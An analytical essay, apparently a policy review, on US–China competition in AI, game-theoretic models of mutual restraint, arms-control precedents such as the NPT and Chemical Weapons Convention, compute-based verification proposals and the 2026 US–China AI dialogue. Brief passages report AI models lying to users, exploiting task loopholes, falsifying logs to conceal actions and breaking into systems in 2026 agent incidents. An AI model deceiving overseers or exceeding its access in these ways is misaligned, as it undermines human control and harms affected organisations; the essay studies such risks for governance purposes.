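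States also give up little by pausing in the model. If both pause, each keeps the same chance of winning later, with no risk of losing control. This describes a slower and safer race better than a ban that might last decades. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. They cite public letters, international summits and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. But founding an institute is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and Trump's talk in September 2026 of winning suggests that concern about safety has not displaced the wish to be first.

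### Slowing down without a treaty

Rivals that can watch each other have another reason for restraint, because either can resume racing if the other does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time, and they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is no danger while the leading company's AI stays within what that research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both companies' profits.

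Suppose racing raises a company's own profits by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 6 percent, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing company. Profits grow by 4 percent a year if both companies race and by 2 percent if both slow down to keep pace with safety research. If going beyond the safe level brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, both companies are better off slowing down together when that risk is above 2 percent. A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up 5 percentage points of growth by slowing down, so it does so only if the risk is above 5 percent.

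Below 2 percent, the companies cannot sustain joint restraint. Between 2 and 5 percent, they may settle into either racing or restraint, and the threat of a renewed race can keep both restrained. Above 5 percent, they can sustain restraint but not constant racing. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of racing speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent, because the companies would give up less growth to keep pace with safety research.

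Restraint has to begin early enough. If AI has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime.

Restraint also depends on how long each company can hide its progress. With a yearly risk of 3 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, restraint in the example holds even if progress stays hidden for almost 12 years. If racing instead raised a company's own profits by 100 percent a year and cut its rival's by 96 percent, restraint would hold only if progress stayed hidden for no more than about seven months. Prompt detection is thus most important when a lead is valuable, as Lipson would expect. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

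Neither company in this model can win outright. If one could gain a decisive lead before its rival found out, the threat of a renewed race would no longer deter it. Both companies also know exactly how much AI is safe, which no real government does.

### What a rival gains from safety

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether AI safety is a public good, like a stable climate or freedom from disease. Freedom from runaway AI would clearly be one, but states would not provide it in the way they protected the ozone layer. Every tonne of CFCs a country cut helped a little, whereas safety from AI may depend on the least careful developer, just as an epidemic may start wherever disease control is weakest.

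This seriously weakens the comparison with ozone, because the United States gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause in AI might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up. If the next developer is just as likely to lose control of its AI, a state that stops alone makes the whole sacrifice and mostly just postpones the danger.

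Some of the research needed to make AI safe also makes it more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues think states can separate shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and many safety tests from work that improves AI's abilities. They consider this much harder for research on making AI pursue the intended goals or making it more reliable. A more reliable system, for example, is less likely to cause an accident but also more useful to an army.

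Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and has improved both safety and performance. Cooperation can also expose secrets, because testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon requires sensitive knowledge about such weapons. A partner might also hide a back door in jointly developed software.

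Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification and shared protocols better suited to cooperation between rivals. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries were safer if neither had an accidental detonation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Relative gains were a small problem because a lock on a warhead does not make it more destructive. A technique that lets a rival safely use a much stronger AI system would be harder to share.

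### How certain is the danger?

Expert estimates of the risk from AI fall on both sides of the level at which a government should stop racing. In the example that sets the harm from loss of control at 100, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent should race against a restrained rival, while one that puts it at 10 percent should not. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 25 percent.

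These estimates are judgements, and governments cannot check them as they could check claims about ozone. Scientists measured the thinning of the ozone layer, and the EPA could estimate how many cases of skin cancer a given cut would prevent. Scher and colleagues have evidence that developers do not fully control today's models, which sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. This evidence makes later failures more plausible, but it does not show how likely a much stronger system would be to escape control, or how much a six-month pause would reduce that risk.

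Fear can also speed up a race if each side thinks the other is less careful. Suppose the American government believes that its own developers would lose control 5 percent of the time and China's 30 percent. The Americans would then expect a 30 percent risk if China races alone, but 17.5 percent if they join and have an even chance of winning, so racing seems safer to them. The Chinese government may believe the reverse. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced models, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him.

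### The agent incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments more concrete evidence that a developer can lose control of its systems. The falsified logs suggest that the systems may also conceal what they are doing, and the Australian breach shows that the harm can reach another country.

Neither incident was close to a permanent loss of control, and we can't tell from them how often a more capable system would cause a catastrophe. Incident reports might eventually measure the danger better, but only if companies disclose their failures or victims notice them. A rise in reports could also mean that more agents were in use or that people had become better at detecting failures.

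Calls for restraint grew in the same months. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei proposed in September that companies slow their progress so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several competing companies supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could protect the leading companies from competition. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs raised similar suspicions, but the limits were still useful.

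The incidents can also encourage a race, because agents that break into systems by accident could do so on purpose for an army. Suppose a government concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that the chance of losing control is 10 percent instead of 3. In the original example, where losing control counts as a loss of 100, that is enough to make the government hold back if its rival does. But if it also concludes that winning is worth 20 instead of 10, racing is the better choice at any risk below about 14 percent, so it still races.

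## Agreements that cover only part of a dual-use technology

Governments that fear AI but also want its military advantages could try to cooperate on only part of the technology. The United States and China might, for example, share safety rules for civilian systems while each kept building military ones. States have made such agreements about other dual-use technologies. An agreement like this can last only if each side can tell whether the other's civilian work really is civilian without revealing too many of its own secrets.

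In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states can control some dual-use technologies and not others, when almost every technology has some civilian use. They argue that two features of a technology determine how severe the trade-off between transparency and security is.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Warships have heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, and turning one into the other takes time. A military drone, however, may look just like one a farmer uses. When the two uses look alike, states cannot verify an agreement just by watching from a distance, so they need better spies or more intrusive inspectors.

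Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Greater integration makes inspection more dangerous, because inspectors who come to check one thing see many others. A uranium plant is separate from the rest of a country's defences, but a drone factory may supply every branch of the armed forces and several industries.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970) | Modest prospects, with little or limited inspection (16 cases, such as warships) |
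| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection (6 cases, such as nuclear material) | Worst prospects (5 cases, such as cyber weapons) |

The cases come from 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. There are more cases than technologies because some technologies changed.

Satellites show the effect of such a change. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from ones that might carry weapons, and according to a 1966 report, hiding bombs in orbit would be extremely hard. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s engineers were building spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled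 to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Rivalry alone cannot explain these failures, because the same two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in those years.

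Soviet military missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964, when the proposed freeze failed, both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the military missiles stood in silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Better satellites and a more equal balance of weapons could also explain why SALT I succeeded, so this case supports the theory less firmly than the anti-satellite talks do.

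The weakest part of the evidence is how Vaynman and Volpe treat exceptions. Biotechnology is one of the five technologies with the worst prospects for agreement, yet governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention. They count the convention as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance. That is a reasonable view of the convention, but a theory is hard to refute if both failed talks and a signed treaty count as support for it.

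### Nuclear power without nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides countries as well as technology. It lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise not to build any, and in return they get a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The five have no such duty, though they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection.

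A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An American official wrote in 1967 that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The negotiators let countries keep such plants and relied on inspectors to find out what the plants were producing.

Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted this because nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

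The inspectors mostly compare a plant's records with their own measurements. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 percent, a loss of 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, could pass as a measurement error. The method is much more reliable in a country that only burns imported fuel in a few reactors.

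Civilian help can end up in a weapons programme. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq joined the treaty but worked on a bomb partly at undeclared sites, and inspectors learned the scale of the effort only after the Gulf War of 1991.

The nuclear bargain depended on a material that every bomb requires and few plants can make. It also depended on the United States and the Soviet Union both wanting to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The two superpowers kept adding warheads of their own while they cooperated on this goal, so the treaty did not weaken either one relative to the other. States can therefore cooperate on the civilian side of a technology while they compete on the military side, but in this case the rivals put most of the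 restrictions on third countries.

### Chemicals and the purpose behind them

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps as a weapon, but allows the same chemical for industry, farming, medicine or research in amounts that suit those uses. Ink makers, for instance, use thiodiglycol, which a weapons maker can turn into mustard gas. The convention allows a country to make ten tonnes of it for its ink industry, but not for shells.

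Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the convention also sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, with the strictest rules for those that have almost no peaceful use. Companies report what they make, and inspectors visit their plants. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an inspection at short notice, though the host may shield equipment and papers unrelated to the suspicion. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

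Chemical weapons had a narrow role in most armed forces, but chemistry is used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe find that this led chemical companies, which wanted to protect their trade secrets, to press for limits on inspections.

Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no member. The United States and Russia had to destroy the two largest stockpiles, and the United States finished in 2023. They could probably accept this because they still had nuclear weapons and because gas is of limited use against troops with masks. A government would find it much harder to give up a weapon it expected to decide a war.

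Syria's case showed the limits of banning a chemical for some purposes while allowing it for others. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over the stockpile it declared, but its air force later dropped chlorine, which the government could legally own for purifying water. International investigators established this only after the attacks.

### Where AI falls

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an army break into someone else's. The army may be able to use the same model with different instructions. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems to tell these uses apart, and that governments would refuse because the same systems will be used throughout their armed forces and industries. They therefore group AI with cyber weapons and satellites, and consider the obstacles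 to controlling it insurmountable.

They derive this forecast from their theory rather than from their comparison, which left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. Those exclusions would cover most military AI. They note that states have never limited the excluded technologies, but add that states had little to gain from doing so. If AI is as dangerous as many researchers fear, states have much more to gain from limiting it.

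The hardware is easier to observe than the software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projects that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Several steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

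But counting chips shows how much computing a country can do, not what the computing is for. It also becomes less informative as developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024, would then need these numbers of chips:

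| Improvement in training methods | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 7,900 |
| 10 times | 2,900 | 790 |
| 100 times | 290 | 79 |

Inspectors could hardly miss 29,000 chips in one place, but 79 would fit in an ordinary office building. An agreement based on chips is therefore most reliable for the largest and newest models, and it becomes less effective at controlling a given level of ability as methods improve.

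### Three proposals

Belfield models one proposal on the NPT. An international agency would check whether each country properly regulated its largest training runs, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Access to chips would replace civilian nuclear help as the reward for accepting inspection. An auditor could do some of the checking remotely by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an unreported run. This method would reveal few secrets because the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use.

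The main objection is that the reward means little to a country that makes its own chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The regime could still bind countries with no chip industry, but it would then also resemble the NPT in leaving the competition between the two strongest states largely alone. Belfield accepts that the case for the regime would be much weaker if training methods improved greatly or developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

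A cartel of leading states would go further and restrict who may build the most powerful AI. Belfield's version is a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would gradually absorb competing projects and share the benefits. He expects it to be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than a race between companies or a project run by one country, but the last claim is hard to reconcile with leaving China out. His plan puts agreements with adversaries in its last phase, and by then China might have seen the project as a bid for dominance and sped up its own. A cartel that included China would avoid this, but the two governments would have to agree on who controlled the strongest systems, and Grieco would expect them to fail to do so.

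Scher and colleagues propose a halt on superintelligence that would prohibit the most dangerous development whatever its purpose, so it does not depend on distinguishing civilian from military use. Inspectors would track chips and check the size of training runs. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had a similar advantage, since anyone could measure a battleship without knowing how its owner meant to use it.

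Research makes a limit on computing hard to maintain. If methods improved tenfold, the limit would have to fall tenfold to prevent the same model from being trained, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research. A few people with a modest number of chips can do some of that work, and inspectors would not find them by counting data centres. A state that believed a lead could be decisive would have the most to lose from missing that kind of cheating.

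### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The agreements between the United States and China in 2026 were much more modest than any of these proposals. The two governments held their first exchange on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Both also negotiate tariffs, so trade negotiators were in charge of the dialogue despite AI's possible importance for security.

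Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and each side gave its own public account of the next step. The White House said that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence) and meet again by November, and that there would be a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The two accounts match closely, except that the White House uses "SI", Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither mentions limits or inspections, and Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover.

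Bessent described broader plans on 10 November, when he said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese wording does not mention military action, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some minimal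 safeguards would be good. When asked what these were, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (2026).

United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but public accounts do not establish that it took place or produced anything. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

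These agreements are shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since neither government has visibly changed what it would otherwise have done. The understanding on military AI goes beyond the promise Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). But American policy had required human judgement over the use of force since 2012, and nobody has said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding might become more demanding in a war, when an army that waited for human approval could lose to one that did not.

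It is also the kind of rule that Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies like AI, because it governs what armies do and not what they possess. They admit that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Even that may be difficult here, because a machine's decision to fire looks the same as a person's from the outside.

The incident channel could be useful even if each government cares only about itself. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Without a warning, there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing takes it for an attack and retaliates, which would do the United States 50 units of harm. A warning lowers that chance to 2 percent, reducing the expected harm by 4 units. Washington will send the warning if it reveals secrets worth 3 units, but not if they are worth 6. The channel would therefore work best for accidents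 that reveal little about the most advanced systems, and a government that received no warning would be no worse off than before the channel existed.

Gong Ke, a Chinese AI expert quoted by Free Press Journal, wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Such a duty would deepen the channel, because each government would have to admit failures it might prefer to hide. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A binding rule on that would affect companies in both countries and would be much closer to the civilian half of a nuclear or chemical bargain. At the November summit, however, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.
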